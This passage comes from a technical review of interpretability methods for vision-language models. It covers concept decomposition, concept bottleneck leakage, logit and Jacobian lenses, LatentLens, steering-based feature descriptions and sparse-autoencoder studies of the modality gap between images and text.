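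Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that text vectors can't fully reconstruct image vectors, because the two sides of the shared space have different geometries. Their method, GRACE, asks for less than an exact copy. It first measures the similarity between the image's vector and each word's vector, and a small trained network then reduces the scores of irrelevant or redundant words. After converting the scores into non-negative weights that sum to 1, it adds up the word vectors and rotates the result:

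rebuilt vector = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ)Q

Each c is a word's vector, written as a row, and Q is a learned orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that is the same for every image. Training favours rebuilt vectors that are closer to their own originals than to other images' originals, and that are about as similar to each other as the originals were. Further terms favour using few words, and using similar words for images in the same category.

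Peirone and colleagues tested how much performance remains when the rebuilt vectors replace the originals. The first row of the table gives accuracy at classifying images, and the other rows give the percentage of searches that ranked a correct match first. COCO and Flickr30k are collections of captioned photographs.

| Test | Original CLIP | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 61.9 | 42.9 | 48.0 |
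| COCO, finding the caption | 51.9 | 32.3 | 41.8 |
| COCO, finding the image | 47.5 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| Flickr30k, finding the caption | 67.2 | 36.4 | 48.5 |
| Flickr30k, finding the image | 63.6 | 36.8 | 42.8 |

Even the better method loses about 14 percentage points on ImageNet. The loss is larger on Flowers102, where the task is to name flower species. GRACE scored 32.1% on it, and the original model scored 63.4%. Accuracy seems to drop most when the classes are similar, but part of the difference between the two datasets may be because GRACE was trained on ImageNet and not on the flower images.

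On one test, however, GRACE's word weights matched human judgments better than the original model's full vectors did. People rated how similar pairs of videos were in location, main subjects, main objects and actions. Similarity between the word weights had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with these ratings. The correlation was 0.52 for the full vectors, which Peirone and colleagues compared with the videos' captions. Dropping information may help when people ignore it too. But the raters judged aspects that the researchers had already named, so the test provides little evidence about distinctions without names.

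The learned rotation helps rebuild the original vectors but makes the explanations agree less with human ratings. With a 700-word list for videos, the score for preserving the original model's choices in a video search task was 67.1 out of 100 without the rotation, 77.9 with it, and 79.9 when any linear transformation was allowed. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.51 to 0.48. When training can transform the word vectors more freely, the weights don't have to agree as closely with what the words mean to people.

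GRACE also returns some words that are only approximately right. "Casio g", which presumably comes from the name of a watch, is among the strongest concepts for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues note that it often appears for devices with digital displays. Readers can infer this connection from several examples, but "casio g" would mislead someone who saw it only for an oscilloscope.

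Peirone and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts may be missing from the list or "may not be readily describable through text", and they leave modelling this residual information to future work. Their experiments don't separate the two possibilities, so the 14-point loss on ImageNet can't be used to estimate how much of the information in CLIP can't be described in words.

### Scores that carry more than their names

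Concept bottleneck models appear to lose far less accuracy. He and colleagues compared theirs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the image vectors. The bottleneck scored 60.7% to the probe's 64.0% at identifying types of aircraft, and 78.2% to 81.5% at classifying textures. On ImageNet the bottleneck was slightly ahead, at 84.1% to 83.9%. For a smaller CLIP model, Wittenmayer and colleagues list a linear probe at 80.2% on ImageNet and several bottlenecks between 78% and 80%.

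Words may capture less of what these classifiers need than it seems, because a bottleneck's final layer usually receives a precise number for every concept on the list, and training can exploit any pattern in those numbers. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't state.

Mahinpei and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2021. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), they showed that continuous scores, such as probabilities, can let a classifier use information about other concepts or about the final answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates this with handwritten digits. Suppose the task is to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". For both a 7 and an 8, the correct answer to each concept is no, so these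 answers don't reveal whether the digit is odd or even.

If the classifier receives probabilities, a typical 7 might score 0.06 for "3" and 0.01 for "4", while a typical 8 might score 0.09 and 0.002 (invented numbers). The classifier can learn that the first pattern usually means odd and the second even. It then gets the right answer from the digit's shape, although its explanation includes only threes and fours.

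Rounding every score to yes or no closes this route. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the difference to measure leakage:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the class, c the yes-or-no concept values, ĉ the continuous scores, and H the remaining uncertainty about the class. Leakage is zero if the exact scores provide no information about the class beyond what the yes-or-no values provide. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead compares predicted scores with correct concept labels. It trains one classifier on the scores and another on the labels, starting with the concepts least related to the class and adding the others step by step. If the classifier trained on predicted scores does better, those scores must contain information about the class that the correct labels do not.

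CLIP's scores are especially open to this because they don't depend only on whether something is in the picture. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images that contained a concept with images that lacked it but belonged to a class associated with it. CLIP often scored the images without the concept higher, with failure rates of 40–50%. A high score for "wheel" may therefore mean that the picture shows a scene where wheels are common.

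Leakage lets a visual difference with no word on the list affect the prediction. The difference can slightly shift the scores for "striped" and "blue", and a classifier can learn to use those shifts, while the printed explanation still contains only ordinary words.

### Replacing the words with nonsense

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested directly whether the descriptive words in CLIP prompts matter by replacing them with random ones. Earlier work had improved classification by adding details from GPT-3, a language model, so that the prompt for "waffle" mentioned a round shape or a grid pattern. Across eight datasets, these details raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.56%. With random words and strings of characters instead, the average was 58.57%.

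They attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of a prompt. If the details helped because of their meaning, picking the best-matching detail for each image should also have worked, but accuracy fell. Some added words did help through their meaning. Stating in the prompt that the classes were all foods or all birds, which resolves ambiguous names, raised the average for the random version to 59.47%.

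This experiment is limited evidence against concept bottlenecks, because every prompt still contained the correct class name. Later studies applied the idea to bottlenecks themselves. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced all the concept names in the VLG-CBM method with meaningless text, and the model could still classify images correctly from only one or two "concepts". This happened because VLG-CBM labels its training images by looking for each concept only in images of the classes it belongs to, so even a nonsense phrase ends up identifying the class. The paper removed this flaw in a second version of VLG-CBM by searching for every concept in every image.

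*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses random strings and terms from Roman law as controls. The legal terms are useful because they are real language that CLIP-style models may have learned something about, but they have no bearing on whether a photograph shows a goldfish. In one of the four VLMs tested, both relevant and irrelevant concepts could produce high scores.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces words with random directions and measures each image along them. As the number of directions grows, accuracy approaches that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Concept directions learned from labelled data or a vision-language model did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

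Linear algebra explains why. An image vector with 512 coordinates is fully determined by its scores along 512 independent directions, whatever those directions mean, and a linear layer can undo the change of coordinates. Sammani and colleagues give an equation that shows the same effect in their own bottleneck, which has no trained final layer:

S = f CᵀC Uᵀ

The row vector f represents the image, the rows of C are the word vectors, the rows of U are the class-name vectors, and S is the list of class scores. Sammani and colleagues observe that if CᵀC is the identity matrix, the words have no effect and S equals f Uᵀ, as in the original classifier. If the rows of C are instead a very large number of directions drawn uniformly at random, CᵀC is almost proportional to the identity, so the ranking of the classes barely changes. A bottleneck can therefore match the original classifier because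 it passes on everything in f.

When SpLiCE could use only a handful of entries at a time, real words did much better than random directions on classification, so word directions can still carry meaning. But the controls show that accuracy is poor evidence for an explanation when the list is long and the classifier can use every score. They also help in interpreting GRACE's 14-point loss. A method limited to a few words may lose more accuracy than an ordinary bottleneck because it lets through less unnamed information.

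### Changing the list or keeping the remainder

A larger list can reduce a large residual where suitable words exist but were left out, as with Bhalla and colleagues' bird and dog names. In Peirone and colleagues' video tests, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 with 79 concepts to 0.51 with 343 and 0.56 with 2,139, so the gains shrank as the list grew. The choice of words can also matter more than their number. On the flower images, accuracy was 32.1% with a list from ImageNet captions and 25.1% with a list from general web captions, although the two lists gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet itself.

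Adding words to the list also adds directions, which improve the fit even if they are random. A fair test of a larger list would compare it with the original list plus the same number of nonsense entries. Adding a word also doesn't help if the text encoder has no useful vector for it, as may happen with "aglet".

Other researchers use images to choose what goes on the list. He and colleagues start with common English words and short combinations of them, then compare each with unlabelled photographs related to the task. They drop words that resemble none of the photographs and words that rarely come up. This filters out concepts that can't be seen, such as a flower's fragrance. It doesn't widen the range of possible descriptions, because every entry is still made of common English words.

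A more thorough approach takes the directions from the image encoder. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE, whose dictionary consists of fixed text vectors, with DN-CBM, which learns its dictionary. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts directions from CLIP's image encoder first, then shows the top images for each direction to a multimodal language model, which writes candidate labels. Learned directions can cover variation that no word on a list matches. They still have to be named afterward, but the label may be a free-text description instead of a list entry.

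The selection rules then determine what happens to directions that are hard to name. *Concepts from Representations* uses a language model to score the candidate labels and keeps those that are easy to see, useful for telling classes apart, and not based on shortcuts such as the background. This is sensible for building a readable classifier, but the published list will omit a direction that reliably separates two classes if none of its candidate labels scores well.

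The remaining option is to keep the unnamed part and mark it as unnamed. PCBM-h, a post-hoc bottleneck that Yüksekgönül, Wang and Zou published in 2023, adds a residual channel, a second route from the original image features to the prediction. In the earlier example, the named route would use the score of 0.6 for "striped", while the second route would use the whole vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) without naming any of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a related proposal by Sawada and Nakamura, who suggested that leakage occurs because the bottleneck is too small to hold all the information the task needs. They added unlabeled concepts so that the bottleneck could hold this information outside the named scores.

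Residual channels restore accuracy, and they can make an explanation less misleading by showing that the named concepts account for only part of the prediction. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* treats such bypasses as another form of leakage, because they give task information a direct route to the prediction. A classifier that learns both routes together can ignore "striped", because the unnamed vector already contains the same information. The drop in accuracy when the channel is switched off shows how much the classifier depends on it, and the paper notes that this drop can be substantial.

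Shang and colleagues (2024) tried to put the unnamed part into words with Res-CBM, which translates PCBM-h's residual vectors into candidate concepts. This can find a word missing from the original list. If the translation fails, the residual might be a single property without a name, in which case someone would have to write a longer description or teach the model a new word. It might also be a mixture of properties that would each be easy to name once separated, and then a different decomposition would help.

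## Methods that let a language model read or describe features

SpLiCE and concept bottlenecks can return only words from a predefined list. A VLM that contains a language model has its own vocabulary and can also write whole sentences. Some researchers turn the vector at an image patch into a score for every token in that vocabulary and read off the highest-scoring ones. Others show the model images that activate a feature, or activate the feature artificially, and then ask the model to describe the feature in writing.

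### The logit lens

A language model represents each token by a vector called a hidden state, which its layers update one after another. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by its unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. In a 2020 post, the writer nostalgebraist proposed applying this last step to hidden states from earlier layers. If h is a hidden state and u(w) is the matrix row for the word w, this "logit lens" computes

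score(w) = u(w) · h

where the dot is an inner product. The words with the highest scores are the readout.

In a model such as LLaVA, image patches pass through the same layers as the text, so the lens also works on patches. Neo, Ong and colleagues first checked that a patch's vector holds information about what the patch shows (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). They replaced the vectors for an object's patches and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576 in LLaVA 1.5, with an average vector. The model then stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the images where it had done so before. Replacing the vectors for 40 random patches had this effect in only 2%.

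They then applied the logit lens to 170 photographs that each contained a large object. In each photograph's best layer, the top token was the object's class name for an average of 23.7% of the object's patches. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B was 6.5% with the same method.

These percentages count only class names, so they leave out words that fit the patch better. On a patterned sweater, for example, the readout included "cross" and "diam", probably the start of "diamond". In another image, the words for "year" and "month" appeared in Chinese and Korean.

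### Comparing patches with words in context

Most patches still had no correct class name. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because the logit lens compares patches with the wrong vectors, not because the language model has no words for what they contain. The rows of the unembedding matrix are used to predict the next token, so the top word may be a likely continuation instead of a description. For example, on a patch of an image that showed the printed word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", as in "couch potato".

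An alternative called EmbeddingLens compares each patch with the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. Each token's vector is the same in every sentence, so it cannot distinguish the senses of a word.

Krojer and colleagues' own method, LatentLens, compares image patches with words in context. They run 2.99 million image captions through the language model and store the words' hidden states at eight layers, with up to 20 examples of each token. For each patch, they find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity and return the words and captions these came from. For example, one patch of a building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, whereas the word without its caption could equally mean tales.

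The tests covered 15 vision-language models. Nine were built for the study by joining one of three image encoders to one of three language models and training only the connector. The other six were existing models. For each sampled patch, GPT-5 received the image with the region marked and the five best words from one method. GPT-5 counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word named something in the region, named something elsewhere in the image, or was conceptually related to the region.

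On average, LatentLens made 68% of patches interpretable, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens. All three methods were applied to the same activations, so the difference comes from the methods themselves. LatentLens also worked well with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text. This shows that features learned from images alone can end up close to the language model's representations of words, once a connector has learned to translate between them.

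LatentLens also helps explain why EmbeddingLens does worse. Patch vectors that have just entered the language model are often most similar to text representations from its middle layers, which already reflect the surrounding words.

GPT-5's verdicts agreed substantially with human ones on 1,020 cases (Cohen's κ of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It also rejected most of the logit lens's words, so it did not accept just any word. But captions contain many words for visible things, such as "sky" and "wall", which are more likely than a random token to fit some part of a photograph. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the result. Giving GPT-5 words retrieved for a different photograph would measure how often such words fit by chance.

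The score also changes little when descriptions become less precise, so it cannot show that the words capture fine distinctions. When Krojer and colleagues kept only a thousandth of the stored vectors, the share of interpretable patches fell from about 72% to 58% in the three models they tested. They explain that a smaller collection mainly makes the descriptions less precise.

The results also vary between models. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The patches it could not interpret may contain something that has no word, or they may need another method.

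### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, drop this assumption by measuring what a direction in an earlier layer does to the output. They change a hidden state h very slightly and calculate how each coordinate of the final hidden state responds. The table of these responses is called a Jacobian matrix. They average it over 1,000 prompts and many positions in the text, which gives one matrix J for each layer:

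J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

readout(h) = softmax(U norm(J h))

U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens with the model's usual rescaling.

A hidden state can make the model more likely to produce a word in one sentence for incidental reasons. Averaging across contexts keeps the effect that a direction tends to have, so the top words are those that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

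*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the lens ranks words only by the inner product between h and one fixed direction per token. The basic lens covers only concepts that a single token can express. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and analyses the errors from nonlinear behaviour. The lens may therefore miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

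The Jacobian lens has the greatest advantage over the logit lens in early layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) gives an example in which the language model Minerva-7B is asked about the Mona Lisa. At 16% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens returned the names of competing painters, while the logit lens returned nothing related. From 64% of the depth onward, the two readouts were almost the same.

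### What lies outside the readout

Gurnee and colleagues also use these word directions to split a hidden state into two parts. They define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of word directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space part of a hidden state is the closest such vector, and the rest is a residual, as in SpLiCE. In their tests on Anthropic's Claude models, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

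The remaining 90% may still be nameable, because a direction can lie mostly outside the J-space even when the concept behind it has an ordinary name. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for named concepts by asking the model to talk about each one and subtracting the average for 100 others. Only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance lay in the J-space.

The small part inside the J-space still had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues edited the hidden states to replace its choice with another item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the J-space part of the concept vectors, and in 5% when they used the rest of the vectors, scaled to the same size.

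A model can also use a property without its name appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When they asked for the part of speech, related words appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. So a word may be missing from the readout only because the task didn't require it.

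### A lens for images and why it uses sets of tokens

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) adapt the Jacobian lens to VLMs. Their method, MC-Lens, calculates one set of matrices for the image encoder and another for the language model. The encoder's matrices trace effects through the connector and the whole language model, so a researcher can read a patch in terms of output words before it reaches the language model. Image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens, so Huang and Wang average over image, text and formatting positions separately and give each group equal weight. They measure effects only on text positions.

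Without further adjustment, the readout from visual states was nearly useless. Words such as "photo" and "image" came out near the top for almost every picture and buried the name of the object. Huang and Wang remove this shared component by subtracting μ, the average state over a set of ordinary photographs:

score(w) = u(w) · norm(J(h − μ))

After this correction, a picture of a bicycle ranks "bicycle" much higher. The readout now describes how the picture differs from an average one.

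A single token is still a poor representation of a concept, partly because of how models divide up text. In Qwen3-VL, "bicycle" with a space before it is one token, but without the space it becomes "b" and "icycle". The vocabulary also contains "bike", "bicycles" and translations, which all express the same concept. A hidden state may also express part of a concept through related words such as "riders" and "road". Huang and Wang expect a concept to be spread over more tokens when it comes from an image, because the input contains no word for it.

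They build the sets in two ways. One collects forms of the name, including inflections, aliases and translations. The other starts from the hidden state for a picture and subtracts the average state for comparable concepts. It finds the word direction that best matches the difference, fits a weight and looks for another word to match what is left. After each new word it refits all the weights, which must be non-negative, and it stops at a chosen number of words. A 25-word set for the Canadian flag gave the largest weights to these tokens:

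| Token | Rank in the readout | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 42.1 |
| Canadian | 7 | 40.7 |
| maple | 116 | 22.6 |
| .c | 865 | 13.4 |
| bc | 7,376 | 10.1 |

"Maple" shows the benefit of using a set of tokens, since it captures something about the flag that forms of the name would miss. The last two tokens are harder to interpret. "Bc" might stand for British Columbia, but the procedure adds whichever directions reduce the error, so a token can enter the set without being part of the concept.

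Huang and Wang tested the sets by changing hidden states in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model received a picture of a national flag and had to name either the country or its capital. They replaced the part of the hidden state that lay along the chosen word directions with the corresponding part from a run with another country's flag. For the country question, the name token alone redirected nearly every answer. For the capital question, using all the forms of the name, about eight directions per concept, redirected fewer than half of the answers, while using five directions chosen by the fitting procedure redirected nearly all the answers.

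The model therefore uses more information about the country than its name token carries. Huang and Wang kept the names of the capitals out of the fitted sets, so the sets did not simply copy over the word for the answer. But the fitting procedure favours directions that account for much of the hidden state, and replacing the state along those directions transfers more of the other flag's information, whatever the words mean. The experiment shows that the set can be used to manipulate the concept, but not that its words describe the concept.

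### Asking for a description

Vocabulary readouts return single words or, with LatentLens, existing captions. A language model can instead write a description of a particular feature. Researchers usually run a large collection of images through the VLM, pick those that activate the feature most and ask a model what they have in common. They often hide the parts of each image where the feature is inactive or mark the active parts with a heatmap.

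Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, propose a method that needs no example images. They give the VLM a plain white image and add the feature's direction d to the image encoder's activations at every patch:

h → h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the added direction. The language model then receives the altered activations and describes the "highlighted element". A combined method adds the direction while the model processes the five images that activate the feature most.

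All three methods were tested on SAE features from the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. The methods that use example images marked the active parts of those images with heatmaps. To score each description, an image generator drew pictures from it, and the test measured how strongly these pictures activated the feature. The table gives the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a randomly chosen photograph does, so 0.5 is chance.

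| Features from | Steering only | Top images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3-14B, middle layer | 0.655 | 0.775 | 0.833 |

Steering was the weakest method on its own, but it added information that the images lacked. The images that activate a feature often share other content, which can end up in the description. One feature's top images led to a description of a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering led to one of dense, thin branches with berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this error among the 300 features on which the two methods' scores for locating the active region differed most. For InternVL3, 125 of these features had a background description from steering but an animal description from images with heatmaps. Adding steering to the images reduced this number only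 to 117, while hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced it to 19.

The count assumes that the steering descriptions are correct. They located these features' active regions well, which supports this assumption. But the sample was chosen for large disagreements, so it can't show how common the error is overall.

Larger language models gave better steering descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues compared the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, keeping the other components fixed, and the scores based on generated pictures rose with each increase in size. A larger model may therefore succeed in describing a feature that a smaller one fails to describe.

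### Gaps that better methods closed

These results support an optimistic view of what words can explain. LatentLens found suitable words for most image patches in models where the logit lens had failed on three quarters of them, so a patch that the logit lens can't read may still have a verbal counterpart. The Jacobian lens recovers words from layers where the logit lens returns noise.

Earlier work found depth and perspective features that seemed unique to DINOv2. Ferrando and colleagues searched their steering descriptions and found apparent counterparts in Gemma 3's encoder, which learned from images paired with text. One description mentioned a blurred background that creates a sense of depth. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that a feature can seem to be missing from a model because nobody has described it yet.

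Many features still lack a good description. Ferrando and colleagues chose the best of the three descriptions for each feature in Gemma 3's middle layer, then discarded features whose best description scored below fixed thresholds. This left about 5,000 of 7,690 active features. The discarded features may be hard to put into words, but an accurate description can also score poorly if the image generator draws it badly or if the segmentation model, which marks the matching region in test images, cannot find that region.

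Still, these successes involve things that people can name. Huang and Wang chose questions with one-word answers and objects with one-word names, and Neo and colleagues looked for class names. Some apparent gaps disappeared with better methods, but this does not mean that all the remaining ones will.

### Answers when there is nothing to name

A vocabulary readout always ranks some token first, even when the vocabulary accounts for little of the hidden state. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "striped" and "blue", with the same directions as before, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and J discards the third coordinate because that coordinate has no average effect on the output. A hidden state of (0.08, 0.06, 0.995) then becomes (0.08, 0.06, 0). If norm rescales vectors to length 1, the result is (0.8, 0.6, 0). A second hidden state of (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives exactly the same readout. The two words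 account for only 1% of the first state's squared length and all of the second's, but the readouts don't show this difference because of the rescaling.

Real vocabularies have more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so almost any direction will match a few tokens slightly. The top-ranked tokens may look meaningful by chance.

Restricting the candidate words makes the problem worse. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) labels each image patch "dog" or "grass", whichever scores higher, so a patch of fence would also get one of those labels. Huang and Wang also colour patches by the best word from a short list, but they leave a patch white if that word ranks below 10,000th in the whole vocabulary. This cutoff is generous, and in a picture of a desk, the region of a plant pot was labelled "cup" in one layer and "plant" in a later one.

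Language models that describe features can also describe one that isn't there, and their fluency makes the answers harder to doubt. Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the white image used for steering, with no feature added. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions correctly described a blank space, but the 27-billion-parameter version, which gave the best steering descriptions, reported a "stylized depiction of a bird in flight". The prompt encourages such answers because it states that the image highlights an element and supplies the start of the sentence describing it. Its request for a general interpretation also discourages fine distinctions.

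Removing the image shows how much of a model's answer comes from other sources. Huang and Wang asked about a skateboard trick called a "grind". With a blank image and no hint in the text, "grind" ranked ninth in the whole vocabulary, and the real picture raised it to first. A top-ten rank would therefore have been weak evidence that the model had recognised the trick. In another test, they asked three questions about different objects in each of 100 scenes and checked whether the right object's name outranked the other two for all three questions. In the later layers, this happened far more often with the real image than with a grey one, so the readout depended on what the image showed.

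A similar check for descriptions replaces the feature with a random direction. When Ferrando and colleagues steered with random directions of the same length as the real features, the probability that a generated picture activated the feature more than a random photograph fell from 0.691 to 0.439, and the generated pictures' average activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008. The real descriptions therefore contained information about their features. But the CLIP similarity between description and images hardly changed, from 0.186 to 0.179, so this score alone could not distinguish a real explanation from an invented one.

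Researchers also need to check whether the model uses what the readout names. Neo and colleagues found number words at background patches in a picture of apples, as if the model had counted the apples there. When they replaced the vectors at those patches, the model's description of the image did not change, and the numbers stayed in the readout. They suspect the numbers were a by-product of the language model's processing. Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied whether the words LatentLens finds affect what a VLM does.

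None of these checks shows that a description is specific enough. Ferrando and colleagues compare the generated pictures with random photographs, which is an easy test to pass. A description could score well even if it fits two similar features equally well, such as Gu and colleagues' features for a pattern's presence and its density. A stricter test would compare the generated pictures with pictures that activate the most similar feature. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* makes a similar comparison between whole objects by repeating its patch maps with "dog" against "cat".

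A researcher can also test a lens on objects that have no established name, as in experiments with nameable and unnameable shapes. Any familiar word the lens returns for such an object is at best an approximation, so the experiment shows what the method does when no right word exists.

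## Evidence from feature dictionaries

Researchers use a lens to interpret one hidden state at a time. An SAE gives them a dictionary of features, so they can count how many respond to pictures, to text or to both. The number that respond only to pictures doesn't reliably show how many features can't be put into words, because many of these features have ordinary names and the count depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE.

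### Features that respond to one modality

In *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues trained SAEs on four VLMs (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2), using 600,000 vectors from COCO's captioned photographs. They gave each feature a modality score:

modality score = average activation on images / (average on images + average on text)

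A feature whose activation averages 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9. In all four models, scores clustered near 0 and 1. Weighting features by energy, the paper's term for average activation, made the pattern even stronger. Nearly all the energy belonged to features that respond to a single modality.

These models can still match photographs with captions, and Papadimitriou and colleagues think that pairs of features make this possible. They score each pair on matching images and captions:

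bridge(i, j) = average of [zᵢ(image) × zⱼ(caption)] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

The bridge score is high if feature i fires on images whose captions activate feature j and the two features have similar directions. An image feature for surfboards, for example, had bridges to a cluster of text features for related descriptions. The score multiplies the two measures, so a pair with nearly perpendicular directions scores close to zero even if the features always fire together. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a verbal counterpart for an image feature.

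Many single-modality features also had directions that separated images from text poorly, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE keeping only the strongest activations. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector is 1 for images and −1 for captions, and the second is the amount of "dog". A photograph of a dog is (1, 0.5) and its caption is (−1, 0.5). A feature with the direction (0.1, 1) scores 0.6 on the photograph and 0.4 on the caption. If the SAE sets everything below 0.5 to zero, the feature fires only on the photograph, so it looks like an image-only feature even though "dog" is a good name for it.

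### Measuring the modality gap

Liang and colleagues described the modality gap in 2022 and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. Others check how well a linear classifier can separate image vectors from text vectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that in CLIP and SigLIP, two images or two captions usually have a higher cosine similarity than an image and a caption.

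Dhimoïla and colleagues object that the classifier and the distance between averages can both miss part of the gap. For example, image vectors could cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and caption vectors around (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both groups would have an average of (0, 0), and no straight line would separate them. But every caption would be about 1.4 away from the nearest image, while every image would have other images close by. Subtracting the averages, as SpLiCE does, would not change this gap. Dhimoïla and colleagues instead measure the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image, and compare the two sets of distances.

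### The equal-energy assumption

Since many dictionaries can explain the same activations, Dhimoïla and colleagues add an assumption to choose between them. If images and text share a concept, they expect its feature to have the same energy in both, where energy now means the average squared activation:

average of zₖ² over images = average of zₖ² over text

A feature can meet this condition without having the same meaning in images and captions. For example, it could fire on a tenth of images because they show water and on a tenth of captions because they mention children. A real shared concept can also violate the condition. Skies are common in photographs, but captions often leave them out, so a "sky" feature may have much more energy on images. The assumption is therefore least reliable for things that people can name but seldom mention.

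The training term is stricter than the assumption. It rewards the SAE when an image and its own caption produce similar codes, the lists of feature activations:

loss = reconstruction error − β × average similarity between paired codes

Identical codes would have equal energy, but the term also requires the same features to fire on the same pairs, so the water-and-children feature is unlikely. The weight β is small, around 0.0001.

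The rise in accuracy from 0.29 to 0.52 on artificial data, mentioned earlier, came from a test in which the assumption held. In a test that broke the assumption by giving shared concepts different directions in each modality, the SAEs scored about 0.82 both with and without the extra term. Dhimoïla and colleagues conclude that the term helps when the assumption holds and does not create spurious shared features when it fails. But an accuracy of 0.52 is far from full recovery, even on data built to suit the method.

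They then trained both kinds of SAE on a million image and text vectors from each of six VLMs. With the extra term, most features responded to both images and text. A few single-modality features had very high energy and acted like constant offsets that mark a vector as an image or a caption. Others responded to things like badly cropped pictures or patterns of names in text. When the researchers removed all single-modality features, the image and text distributions merged almost completely.

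One paper claims that shared features carry the entire alignment signal, the information that lets the model match images with text. The paper's removal test largely supports this. A measure of lost retrieval performance stayed at 0.021 or below for five of the models, but it was 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model, which isn't negligible.

Another, less favourable measure divides the alignment explained by shared features by the alignment explained by single-modality features. With the extra term, this ratio ranged from 1.5 for SigLIP2 to 16.6 for the larger OpenCLIP model. If the two parts add up to the whole, shared features explain about 60% of the alignment in SigLIP2 and 94% in the larger OpenCLIP model. In the paper's results, the extra term raised the ratio more than tenfold only for the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 for the other five, although the paper claims a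 more than tenfold increase across models.

All these tests use the SAE's reconstructions, which omit about 12% to 26% of the variance in the original vectors. A visual distinction in the omitted part would not appear in the dictionary as either a shared or an image-only feature.

### One concept along two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues question whether a shared concept has a single direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, they trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors, then looked for pairs of features that fired on matching images and captions. In CLIP, the activations of an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the features' directions were about 55 degrees apart (a cosine distance of 0.42). A pair for policemen was 60 degrees apart. Features that fired together more consistently tended to be closer in direction,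 but in all four VLMs tested, even the best-matched pairs usually had clearly different directions.

Lee and colleagues prove that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with enough capacity reconstructs very sparse data best by giving each direction its own feature. A concept such as baseball then gets two features, one for pictures and one for text, which would explain why ordinary SAEs find so many single-modality features.

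An SAE with too few features has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those that are close together, regardless of what they mean. If the image direction for "baseball" is closer to the text direction for "cricket" than to the text direction for "baseball", a feature that merges the first two will respond to both modalities but have no single correct label.

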